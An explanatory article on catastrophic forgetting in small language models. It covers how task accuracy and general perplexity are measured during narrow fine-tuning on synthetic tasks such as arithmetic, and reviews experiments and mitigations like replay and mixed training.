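# Catastrophic forgetting in small language models: task accuracy against general perplexity in narrow fine-tuning

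## What is catastrophic forgetting in a small language model?

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training a neural network on something new destroys what it had learned before. In language models, this usually happens during fine-tuning. For example, training a model that predicts ordinary text fairly well on a narrow task, such as adding three-digit numbers, can make it good at addition but worse at predicting ordinary text than it was before. The gain is measured by the share of sums the model gets right and the damage by its perplexity on ordinary text, so the two are in different units.

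### Predicting the next token

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and in arithmetic tasks it is often a single digit. In Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), an example model given the words "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the", while "of" ranks far lower. To produce text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

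The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, most of which are called weights. Jurafsky and Martin put current models at anywhere from under a billion to many trillions of parameters. In experiments on forgetting, "small" means roughly 2 million to 1.5 billion. People download and use some models near the top of that range. Models with a few million parameters are made for research, because they take little enough compute to be trained from scratch many times. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) did most of their work in *Forgetting in Language Models* with models of up to 46 million parameters for this reason. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) built five models of between 41 million and 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned them 1,500 times in all, which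 would be prohibitively expensive with a model a thousand times larger.

In pretraining, a language model processes billions of tokens from web pages, books and encyclopedia articles. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token is already in the text. The result is the base model. Fine-tuning continues training from the base model's weights on a smaller, more specific dataset, often with exactly the same procedure. Bethune and colleagues' largest model was pretrained on 100 billion tokens, while their fine-tuning datasets contained between 300,000 and 30 million tokens.

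### Loss and perplexity

Training needs a number to push down, and for language models that number is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability shrinks. (The general formula for cross-entropy compares two whole probability distributions. Here the true distribution puts 1 on the actual next token and 0 on everything else, so all the other terms vanish.) Over a text of n tokens one takes the average:

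loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at that position, given all the real tokens before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which comes to the same thing as inverting the probability of the whole text and taking the n-th root:

perplexity = e^(loss) = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

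Suppose a text begins "The winter was so cold that" and continues "the lake froze solid", and a model gives the four tokens of the continuation these invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| lake | 1/8 | 2.079 |
| froze | 1/4 | 1.386 |
| solid | 1/4 | 1.386 |

The losses add up to 5.545, so the average is 1.386 and the perplexity is e to the power 1.386, which is 4. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is also 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

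If fine-tuning on sums lowers the probability of "lake" from 1/8 to 1/128 and leaves the other three probabilities unchanged, the loss rises to 2.079 and the perplexity doubles to 8. The perplexity would also double if all four probabilities halved. A doubled perplexity can therefore come from one badly mispredicted word or from a mild loss of confidence across all the words.

The models of Bethune and colleagues chose among 32,000 tokens, so uniform random guessing would give a perplexity of 32,000, or a loss of about 10.4 nats. In one set of experiments, Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models to a loss of 3.2 nats on English text, a perplexity of about 24.5. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, adding 0.1 nats to the loss always multiplies perplexity by about 1.105. A three-point rise in perplexity therefore matters much more for a model that began at 10,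 where it is a 30% increase, than for one that began at 100, where it is 3%.

*Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook, warns that perplexity depends on how many tokens a text breaks into, so models that split text differently are hard to compare. This usually isn't a problem in fine-tuning, because the base model and its fine-tuned version normally split text the same way. Their perplexities can be compared directly as long as the test text stays the same. When that text is unrelated to the fine-tuning task, the result is the general perplexity, though how much it rises depends on the text chosen.

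### What a narrow synthetic task looks like

A narrow synthetic task is a single task whose examples come from a program or a rule. Here is one complete example, in the format that Marek and colleagues used for addition:

add 3 4 7 | 5 8 9 = 0 9 3 6

It means 347 + 589 = 936. The leading zero keeps every answer four digits long, since two three-digit numbers can add up to as much as 1,998. A few lines of code can generate any number of these examples, although there are at most a million different pairs of three-digit numbers. The same researchers made three similar tasks: reversing digits, sorting them, and adding modulo 1,000.

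General text looks more like this:

The ferry was late again, so we ate our sandwiches on the pier.

Many words could follow "we ate our", so even an excellent model has to spread its probability among them, and its loss on general text never gets near zero. Only one string of digits is correct after the equals sign in the sum, and a model that has learned to add can put nearly all its probability on it. If the program drew the digits of the question at random, no model can do better than 1/10 on each, a loss of about 2.3 nats per digit, however well it adds. An average over the whole line would mix these unpredictable digits with the digits of the answer.

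Task accuracy avoids the mixture because it scores only the answer. It is the share of held-out examples (those kept out of training) that the model answers exactly right. It gives no partial credit, so an answer of 0 9 3 7 to the sum above is counted as wrong, just as 5 5 5 5 would be. It also ignores how confident the model was, whereas perplexity registers every shift in probability, even when the most likely token stays the same. A change in one measure therefore can't be converted into an equivalent change in the other. Whether an increase in accuracy from 5% to 95% justifies an increase in general perplexity from 25 to 30 depends on what the model is for.

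### Where the idea came from

Neural networks showed this kind of forgetting before language models existed, and the best-known early case also involved addition. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the seventeen sums that contain a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got them all right. Then they taught it the seventeen sums that contain a two. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training on the twos, to 1% after five more rounds, and to zero by the fifteenth. At first the network even got 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 wrong, although they were on both lists.

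McCloskey and Cohen also trained a network on word pairs, following a much older experiment on people by Barnes and Underwood. The volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for instance), then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the old pairs gradually, while the network forgot them almost at once. A network trained on both lists together learned both, so it could store all the pairs, and the forgetting came from learning the lists one after the other.

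The word "catastrophic" comes from this contrast with people. Researchers already expected new learning to interfere somewhat with old, but McCloskey and Cohen were alarmed by how sudden and complete the interference was. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found a similar result in networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they studied new ones. They also did not steadily improve at telling studied items from unstudied ones as they learned more, and sometimes they got worse.

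French attributes catastrophic forgetting to shared weights. A network that stores everything it learns in one set of weights can generalise from old examples to new ones, but changing those weights for a new example disturbs what it learned from the old ones. Researchers call the underlying difficulty the stability–plasticity problem, because a system must be plastic enough to learn and stable enough to keep what it has learned. New learning does not always cause severe forgetting, however. French reports that McRae and Hetherington eliminated catastrophic interference in highly regular domains by first training a network on a random sample from the domain. New examples then resembled what the network had already learned and did little damage.

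McRae and Hetherington's finding covers new examples of the same kind as the old ones. Within that limit, it should be encouraging for language models, since pretraining is an enormous random sample from a highly regular domain. A narrow synthetic task is close to the opposite case, because lines of digits do not much resemble that domain.

### What a language model stands to lose

The early networks had one old task and one new task, so the old one could be tested directly. A base model has no single old task to test, because its pretraining covered grammar, facts, spelling, some computer code and much else through next-token prediction. The survey *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates two kinds of forgetting. Horizontal forgetting is the loss of earlier tasks in a long sequence, as with McCloskey and Cohen's sums. Vertical forgetting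 is the loss of general knowledge as a model moves from broad pretraining to a specialised use. If a base model predicts encyclopedia articles less well after fine-tuning on arithmetic, that is vertical forgetting. Marek and colleagues trained a model of 2 million parameters on four tasks involving digits, one after another. Forgetting between these tasks is horizontal, since the model could lose its ability to add when it learned to reverse digits, and the experiment did not measure its general English.

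No single test covers everything a base model can do, so researchers need a stand-in. Bethune and colleagues use the loss on pretraining text, arguing that a model that predicts a sufficiently diverse collection of text well must have general knowledge, and they count any increase in that loss as forgetting. Marek and colleagues instead define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, and Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, measured how far a fine-tuned model had moved from the base model's predictions. These two measures can differ from Bethune and colleagues' because a prediction can change without getting worse. A rise in general perplexity does mean that predictions have become worse, because the fine-tuned model gives the real text a lower probability than the base model did.

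The meaning of "catastrophic" has also broadened. In 1989 it described a fall from perfect performance to none within a few rounds of training. Papers on language models now use "catastrophic forgetting" for declines of any size, including an increase in loss too slight for a user to notice, so the size of the decline is clear only from the reported measurements.

### Three curves

A fine-tuning run produces at least three curves worth plotting, and readers make many errors when they confuse them. Bethune and colleagues show all three in one figure, for models they fine-tuned on limited amounts of specialised text.

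The training loss is the model's loss on the examples it is trained on. In these runs it falls towards zero because the model goes over a small dataset many times and memorises it. A low training loss alone is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the task.

Held-out task performance is how well the model does on examples of the task that it never trained on. One can plot it as a loss or, for arithmetic problems, as task accuracy. With limited data, the held-out loss follows a U shape. It falls while the model learns patterns that carry over to new examples, then rises as the model overfits, when further training mostly adds memorised detail. Bethune and colleagues follow the common practice of using the model with the lowest held-out loss as the final model.

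The general loss is measured on text unrelated to the task. If the fine-tuning mix contains no general text, this loss rises from the start and keeps rising. By the time the held-out loss on the new material reaches its lowest point, the general loss is already higher than the base model's. Stopping there guards against overfitting but does not bring the general loss back down.

With a synthetic task, the task and general curves can separate even more sharply. If a program generates new sums at every step, the model has little chance to memorise particular examples, so the training loss and held-out loss stay close together and may both look excellent throughout. Neither is measured on ordinary text, so the general loss can rise a long way without showing in the training log, unless someone has set aside some ordinary text and measured the base model on it before fine-tuning.

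## How is damage to general text modelling measured?

Researchers measure the damage by comparing the base and fine-tuned models' losses on the same ordinary text. The fine-tuned model's loss means little without the base model's, since a loss of 3.5 nats could be much worse than before for one model and an improvement for another.

### From a corpus to a number

The most direct test uses held-out text from the same source as the pretraining data. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and used perplexity on C4 to measure how much general modelling ability the models kept after fine-tuning. People who download a model often have to use a similar public corpus instead, because the developer has kept the pretraining data private. Kalajdzievski tested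 a 7-billion-parameter model, Llama 2 chat, on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, because the text is dense with information and nearly every language model's pretraining data includes it. *PLATE* (2026) uses the smaller WikiText-2 to test a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Middle English.

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, and the script cuts the sequence into windows no longer than the model can read at once. One pass through the original model gives the loss on every token in a window, and the script averages these losses over the whole corpus. It then scores the fine-tuned model on the same windows.

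Suppose the loss was 3.20 nats before fine-tuning and 3.50 after. The perplexities are 24.5 and 33.1, and the second is 1.35 times the first. The ratio depends only on the difference in loss:

perplexity after / perplexity before = e^(loss after − loss before) = e^0.30 = 1.35

A rise of 0.30 nats in loss is equivalent to a 35% rise in perplexity. In *When to Review* (2026), further training on new documents nearly tripled a 3-billion-parameter model's perplexity on a set of factual statements, a rise of about 1.1 nats. Periodic review of old material limited the increase to about 30%, or 0.26 nats.

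Subtracting one perplexity from another is less reliable, because the same rise in points is a larger increase in loss for a model that started with a lower perplexity. Springer and colleagues report such differences for base models that started at different levels. Their conclusion still holds, because the models with more pretraining started lower and showed larger rises, so the trend in nats must be steeper than the one they plotted.

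Averaging perplexities over several corpora raises a similar problem, because the hardest corpus has the most influence on the average. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) tests how well models handle unfamiliar text by averaging their perplexities on WikiText-103, C4 and LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels. If a model's perplexity is 20 on one corpus and 100 on another, a 10% rise on the second increases the average as much as a 50% rise on the first. Averaging the losses instead gives equal weight to equal percentage rises in perplexity.

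### When the loss rises and nothing has been forgotten

Details of the scoring script can shift the loss by as much as a real case of forgetting does. If the script cuts a long text into separate blocks, for example, the first tokens of each block are hard to predict because they have almost no context. Overlapping windows avoid this, because the script scores only the later tokens in each window and uses the earlier ones as context. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports that GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 19.44 on WikiText-2 with separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 with windows that advanced 512 tokens at a time.

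The model and the text were identical, yet the scores differ by 0.17 nats. Anyone who copied the lower figure from a paper as the base model's score, then tested a fine-tuned model with separate blocks, would report forgetting that never happened. Both methods are in regular use. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, explain that their widely used testing software uses separate blocks because overlapping ones require more compute.

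Evaluation windows can also be too long. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) describes a model trained on 512-token windows that scored 0.600 bits per byte on code within that length. On windows about twice as long, its score worsened to 0.843.

A subtler error involves the start-of-text token, the marker that opens each sequence. Marek and colleagues gave each corpus its own marker. They explain in an appendix that with one generic marker, the measured pretraining loss would rise even if the model had forgotten nothing, because the marker would not indicate which kind of text followed. For example, after fine-tuning on sums that open with the same marker as ordinary text, a model would predict "add" as the first token and give almost no probability to the first word of an encyclopedia article.

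The size of this error depends on the window's length. If the first word becomes a thousand times less probable, its own loss rises by 6.9 nats. This raises the average loss by 0.43 nats over a window of 16 tokens, but by only 0.03 over 256 tokens, the length that Marek and colleagues used. Plotting the loss by position reveals the error, because the whole rise occurs at the start of the window.

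Tokenisers cause trouble only when the comparison involves different base models, because a tokeniser that cuts text into longer pieces leaves the model with fewer but harder predictions. The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters:

bits per byte = (loss / ln 2) × (tokens / bytes)

At four bytes per token, a loss of 3.20 nats per token is 1.15 bits per byte. This conversion is easy to get wrong. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* reports that an early script divided by ln 2 but not by the number of bytes per token.

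*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte depends on the tokeniser, although many papers call it independent. The paper compares untrained models that give every token the same probability. A measure independent of the tokeniser would score them all alike, but on English web text the score was best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens and worse with smaller or larger ones. This matters less for measuring forgetting, because each model is compared with its own earlier score. The rise in bits per byte shows how much less probable the model finds the same text after fine-tuning.

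The choice of corpus can also hide forgetting. Kalajdzievski argues that if the base model never predicted a corpus well, it had little knowledge of it to forget, and its loss may be about equally bad before and after fine-tuning. Very familiar text has the opposite problem. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, warns that a model tested on its own training data can have an extremely low perplexity because it has memorised passages. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, measured forgetting on WikiText-2 and noted that their model's pretraining data had included Wikipedia. A rise in perplexity on such text may reflect both the loss of memorised articles and a general decline in prediction. Held-out pretraining text avoids both problems.

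### Comparing a model with its former self

Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, so even in a perfectly run test, gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about compressed models, whose weights have been rounded or partly removed to save memory. If compression adds symmetric noise to the log-probabilities, perplexity stays the same however large the noise.

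Kalajdzievski's alternative avoids the cancellation. It keeps the ordinary loss formula but replaces the token that actually came next with the base model's own prediction. The result is the cross-entropy between the two models, and it goes up when the fine-tuned model moves away from what the base model would have predicted, whether or not the base model was right. If p(v) is the base model's probability for a token v and q(v) is the fine-tuned model's, the cross-entropy at one position is a sum over the whole vocabulary, and it splits into two parts:

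−Σ p(v) ln q(v) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v) + Σ p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the base model's prediction, which measures how uncertain the base model was. Fine-tuning can't change it. The second term is the KL divergence from the base model to the fine-tuned one, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The cross-entropy therefore stays a constant amount above the KL divergence throughout a fine-tuning run. Kalajdzievski notes that the cross-entropy is above zero even before fine-tuning, because the base model doesn't put all its probability on a single prediction.

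Here is an invented example with a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Token | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| a | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| his | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The entropy is 1.03 nats and the cross-entropy is 1.13, so the KL divergence is 0.10. If the next word in the text was "a", the ordinary loss fell from 1.20 nats to 0.69, so the fine-tuned model predicted this word better even though it had moved away from the base model.

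Kalajdzievski supports the measure with an example in which Llama 2 chat was fine-tuned for 200 updates on 6,400 examples from OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its accuracy on the harder part of ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science, fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as the base model on only 67.2% of the questions.

Some of those changes were corrections, and others replaced one wrong answer with another, so not all of them were damage. Given the three percentages, anywhere from 2% to about 17% of the questions could have gone from right to wrong. Luck also accounts for some of these losses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. If its accuracy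 is a, it gets (1 − a) / (k − 1) of the questions right by luck. Multiplying this by the share of wrong answers after training gives the share of questions expected to go from right to wrong by luck alone. For the ARC scores, with four options, that is 0.153 × 0.48, or about 7% of the questions.

Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern in compressed models, where accuracy changed by at most two points while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Answers changed most often when the model's top two options had been nearly tied. Agreement with the base model is thus a sensitive measure of change, but it can't be used to distinguish a lost fact from a changed guess.

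Dutta and colleagues prefer measures of distance because a compressed model is supposed to behave just like the original. Most people want the same from a fine-tuned model on text unrelated to the task. KL divergence suits that aim, and ordinary loss suits the narrower question of whether predictions have become worse. If the test text was sampled from the base model's own probabilities, the ordinary loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant, averaged over enough text. Marek and colleagues derive this in order to use such text in training, but researchers without the pretraining data can also use it as a test corpus.

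KL values from different corpora are hard to compare. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models and counted how often the most probable token changed. For one model on one corpus, the count grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so four times the divergence meant about twice as many changed predictions. Across models and corpora, the same divergence could mean up to four times as many changes for one pairing as for another. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability (0.2 in the table above), matched the share of changed predictions much more consistently. The copies were not fine-tuned, so the exact ratios may not apply to fine-tuned models.

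### Why not just use benchmarks?

A benchmark such as ARC is a more direct test of abilities people care about than next-token probabilities are, but small models often score too close to chance for it to detect forgetting reliably. Suppose a small base model scores 28% on a test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. Harmon and colleagues' formula estimates that it answers (4 × 0.28 − 1) / 3, or 4%, of the questions without guessing. If fine-tuning erased that ability entirely, the score would fall by only three points, and the standard error of the score on a test of 1,000 questions is 1.4 points.

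Springer and colleagues chose perplexity for their small models because they considered it smoother and less noisy than accuracy. Perplexity on a million-token corpus uses a million small measurements, while accuracy on a 1,000-question test uses only 1,000 right-or-wrong results.

Benchmark scores also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, on ARC in two common formats. The model scored 38.0% when they compared the probabilities of the full answers and 26.6% when it had to pick a letter. Using the same format before and after fine-tuning removes most of this problem but not all, because fine-tuning can change how a model handles the format. Harmon and colleagues saw models specialised for programming answer a plain factual question and then continue into code, which made the answer hard to extract.

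Perplexity is limited as a measure of damage because a given rise in it does not correspond to the loss of a particular skill. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared models trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenisers and found that bits per byte on a benchmark's own text correlated only weakly with the benchmark score. The strongest correlation was −0.30, on a test of school mathematics. Their models differed in tokeniser rather than in fine-tuning, so the result is only a reason for caution about treating general loss as a measure of ability. Different tests are needed to determine whether a model has lost knowledge.

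### Loss as lost pretraining

A rise of 0.3 nats is hard to picture, and its importance depends on the starting loss. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that reducing a model's loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than reducing it from 3 to 2. One solution is to estimate how much pretraining would have produced the damaged model's loss. The paper trains four undamaged models of 34 to 254 million parameters, fits the curve loss = α × C^(−β), where C is training compute, and uses it to find the compute that corresponds to any given loss.

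With a hypothetical β of 0.05, a rise from 3.20 to 3.50 nats is equivalent to losing five sixths of the compute, and with a β of 0.1, about three fifths. A small rise in loss can therefore correspond to a large loss of training compute, but the estimate is only as accurate as the fitted curve.

Marek and colleagues express forgetting as an equivalent reduction in pretraining tokens. A score of 90% means that the fine-tuned model has the same pretraining loss as if it had been pretrained on 10% fewer tokens. The equivalence holds only for average loss, so a model damaged by fine-tuning on arithmetic may make different mistakes from one whose pretraining stopped early, even if their losses are equal.

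### Comparing two methods fairly

A method that barely trains the model will barely damage it. This makes a comparison after an equal number of steps misleading, as these invented results for two ways of teaching addition illustrate:

| Steps | Accuracy, method A | Rise in general loss, A | Accuracy, method B | Rise in general loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 0.10 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.22 | 45% | 0.09 |
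| 2,000 | 97% | 0.35 | 90% | 0.26 |

The fair way to compare methods is at equal task performance. By the time each method reaches 90% accuracy, method B has done 0.26 nats of damage, against 0.22 for method A. After 1,000 steps, method B seems to do less than half as much damage as method A, but it has also taught the model only half as much. In several experiments, Marek and colleagues compared methods at equal performance by fine-tuning every model until it reached the same loss on the new material. They counted runs that hadn't reached that loss after 100 passes through the data as failures, so that methods that didn't learn the material wouldn't be credited with doing little damage.

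A trade-off plot puts task performance on one axis and general loss on the other, so it compares methods at every level at once. Each run is a point, or a curve if researchers test the model repeatedly during training. The best runs, those that no other run beats on both axes, form a frontier. One method beats another wherever its frontier shows lower general loss at the same task performance. In Mosbach and colleagues' experiments with BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, the failed runs belong in the worst corner of such a plot because they never learned the task and damaged general prediction more than the successful runs did.

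Accuracy is a less useful axis for plotting general loss once a model gets nearly every sum right. Runs that stopped at 99% and runs that continued long afterwards have nearly the same accuracy but very different general losses. The loss on the answer digits distinguishes these runs because it keeps falling after accuracy levels off.

Each method also needs to be tested at a range of settings, especially learning rates, which control how far each update moves the weights. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) varies the main settings of every method before comparing frontiers. Skipping this step can reverse a conclusion. Dan Biderman and colleagues (not the team behind the evaluation guide) reported in 2024 that LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, learns less and forgets less than ordinary fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency*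 (2026) reproduces that result when each method is run only at its best learning rate for the task. But over a range of learning rates on GPT-2, ordinary fine-tuning generally had the better frontier, because lowering its learning rate also made it learn less and forget less. Marek and colleagues' comparison with LoRA used one small learning rate for every method, so it also compares single settings.

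Choosing the run with the highest task score is risky for the same reason. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) examines all the learning rates with task scores within three percentage points of the best. On some tasks, some of these runs had lost more than 12 points on earlier abilities, and the task score was almost no help in identifying them.

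## What do experiments on narrow synthetic tasks show?

Fine-tuning on a narrow synthetic task can wipe out earlier abilities within a few hundred to a thousand steps. Researchers have seen this with arithmetic, digit manipulation and invented facts. Most measured the damage by accuracy on other tests, and few recorded general perplexity. The evidence that narrow training does harm is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how much it raises the loss on ordinary text.

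### Four digit tasks in a row

In the simplest case, Marek and colleagues trained a 2-million-parameter model on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. With standard training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as it learned new ones. The model could in principle have distinguished the tasks, because a sum opens with the word "add". But during training on reversal it saw only reversal problems, so training didn't penalise it for reversing the digits of a sum.

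To prevent the forgetting, the researchers froze a copy of the model before each new task and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks. A language model learns to predict the questions as well as the answers, so it can generate whole problems. Training on these problems alongside the new task eliminated the forgetting. Two million parameters were therefore enough for all four tasks, and the forgetting came from learning them one after the other, as with McCloskey and Cohen's word lists.

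This model had no pretraining on general text, so the experiment can't show how training on a narrow task affects general prediction. It is also an easy case for replay, because a modest sample of three-digit problems represents the earlier tasks well. A pretraining corpus is too varied for a modest sample to cover fully.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that training on web text can also cause forgetting. Models trained first on synthetic data got worse at predicting it after they switched to web text. Spreading the same amount of synthetic data through the whole run, at 5% of every batch, prevented this. So a model can lose whatever its current training leaves out, whether that is synthetic data or web text.

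### Arithmetic against language understanding

The first experiments on how arithmetic training affects a model already trained on English used BERT and its relatives. *Overcoming Barriers to Skill Injection in Language Modeling* (Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan, 2022) trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 21,838 additions and subtractions for 50 passes through the data. *Learning Non-linguistic Skills without Sacrificing Linguistic Proficiency* (2023), by the same researchers, trained the full-size BERT on 41,250 arithmetic problems for 60 passes. The model then solved 96.6% of held-out problems with numbers in the training range, but only 7.2% of those with numbers just above it.

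Both studies measured the damage with GLUE, a collection of nine tests of language understanding. A model like BERT needs another round of fine-tuning on each test's own training data before it can take the test. The scores therefore show how good a starting point for learning remained after the arithmetic. These are some of the 2023 results:

| Test | What the model has to judge | BERT | BERT after arithmetic |
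|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 83.85% | 32.73% |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 90.55% | 50.53% |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 65.34% | 47.29% |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 91.62% | 88.07% |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 56.33% | 56.33% |

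CoLA's score is a correlation, so 0 means no better than chance. On MNLI, QNLI and RTE, BERT's scores after arithmetic training are within a hundredth of a point of what a model gets by giving the same answer to every question. BERT had evidently failed to learn these tests at all in its second round of fine-tuning. An undamaged BERT sometimes fails this way too, as in the runs that Mosbach and colleagues studied, so a single such score could be bad luck. But DistilBERT showed the same pattern on average over two runs, with CoLA falling from 0.48 to 0 and MNLI from 81% to 36%, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

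Sharma and colleagues conclude that forgetting varies greatly between tasks, and cite the pronoun test as one where BERT's score did not fall at all. But a model could get the same score, 56.33%, by always giving the more common answer, so BERT had no ability on that test to lose. The film reviews are better evidence of uneven damage, because BERT did well on them before and after. Single words such as "dull" often show whether a review is positive, so a model can probably do well on that test even if it has lost much of its ability to process sentence structure.

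To prevent forgetting, Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020), in *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*, continued training their model GenBERT on BERT's original task of filling in masked words while also training it on synthetic number problems. When Sharma and colleagues tested GenBERT, it solved all the held-out arithmetic problems in the training range and still scored 83.00% on MNLI.

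Reynolds (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, ran a more direct test on Flan-T5-Base, a model with 250 million parameters. The model already follows instructions and writes out its answers, so it can be tested on MNLI without a second round of fine-tuning. Reynolds trained it on 392,702 program-generated equations from DeepMind Mathematics, such as "Solve 24 = 1601c − 1605c for c." In other runs, Reynolds mixed in examples from MNLI's training set. Each run went through the equations three times, which took about 4,600 steps without mixing.

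| Fine-tuning data | Equations solved | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Equations only | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| 15 equations to 1 MNLI example | 11.7% | 83.8% |
| Equal numbers of each | 12.0% | 86.2% |
| MNLI only | 1.6% | 86.9% |

Training on equations alone cost the model 64.5 points on MNLI and gained it 8.9 points on equations. Most of the damage came early. In tests on 1,000 questions every 500 steps, MNLI accuracy fell below 40% within the first 1,000 steps, while accuracy on equations took about 2,000 steps to reach 10%. (The paper's abstract puts the entire fall within the first 1,000 steps, but its account of the training curves has the model reaching 16.5% only later.)

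The final MNLI score is well below the 33% or so that random guessing among the three labels would give. A model that had only lost the ability to compare sentences should have scored about that much, so this one was probably often writing something other than a label. It may well have answered with numbers, since every correct answer in thousands of training steps had been a number. If it guessed at random whenever it did give a label, then about half of its answers were labels. The 64.5-point drop therefore probably combines a loss of understanding with a change in the form of the answers, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

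Mixing worked very well by this measure. Even the run with one MNLI example for every 15 equations ended above the base model's MNLI score, and the differences in equation accuracy are too small to mean anything in single runs. But the mixed runs trained on MNLI, the same task used to measure forgetting, so they show that the model could learn both tasks together, not that its other abilities survived. A model that had forgotten how to summarise or translate could have scored just as well.

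The model also never became good at the equations, so severe forgetting does not require mastery of the new task. Reynolds suggests that the model was too small, since a 780-million-parameter version reached 90.8%. But the larger model trained on 2 million equations, about five times as many, so the extra data may have helped as much as the extra size.

### New facts against old ones

A synthetic task can also consist of facts to memorise. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model for 16,000 steps on facts about 64,000 invented people. It then fine-tuned the model on between 1,000 and 16,000 new people and tracked loss and accuracy on the facts about both groups.

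Recall of the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, although some accuracy survived. By that point the model had learned very little about the new people, but it began to learn the new facts with longer training. The collapse was worse when there were more new people to learn. Including some of the original people in the fine-tuning data reduced the loss and helped restore the corrupted facts, but did not fully prevent the damage.

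In the same study, fine-tuning the model on a subset of the original people did no such damage. Narrowing the training data was therefore not enough to cause the collapse, which depended on the facts being new. During the collapse, the model's attention patterns, which set how much it draws on each earlier token, changed very little. The model probably still drew on the right name but no longer retrieved the right facts from it.

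A plausible reason so much of the damage comes early is that a model that is still bad at a new task has a high loss, which tends to produce large changes in the weights. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper bound on how much forgetting a single step can cause. With a constant learning rate, the bound is highest when the loss on the new data is high. The bound doesn't predict how much forgetting will actually occur, but it is consistent with the early collapses in both the fact experiment and Reynolds's.

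### Perplexity at successive checkpoints

One could measure the trade-off directly by fine-tuning a small public model such as GPT-2 or Pythia on addition, saving a checkpoint every few hundred steps, and recording each checkpoint's accuracy on sums and perplexity on WikiText or C4. This would take little compute, but published runs of this kind are hard to find, and the closest experiments each lack part of this setup.

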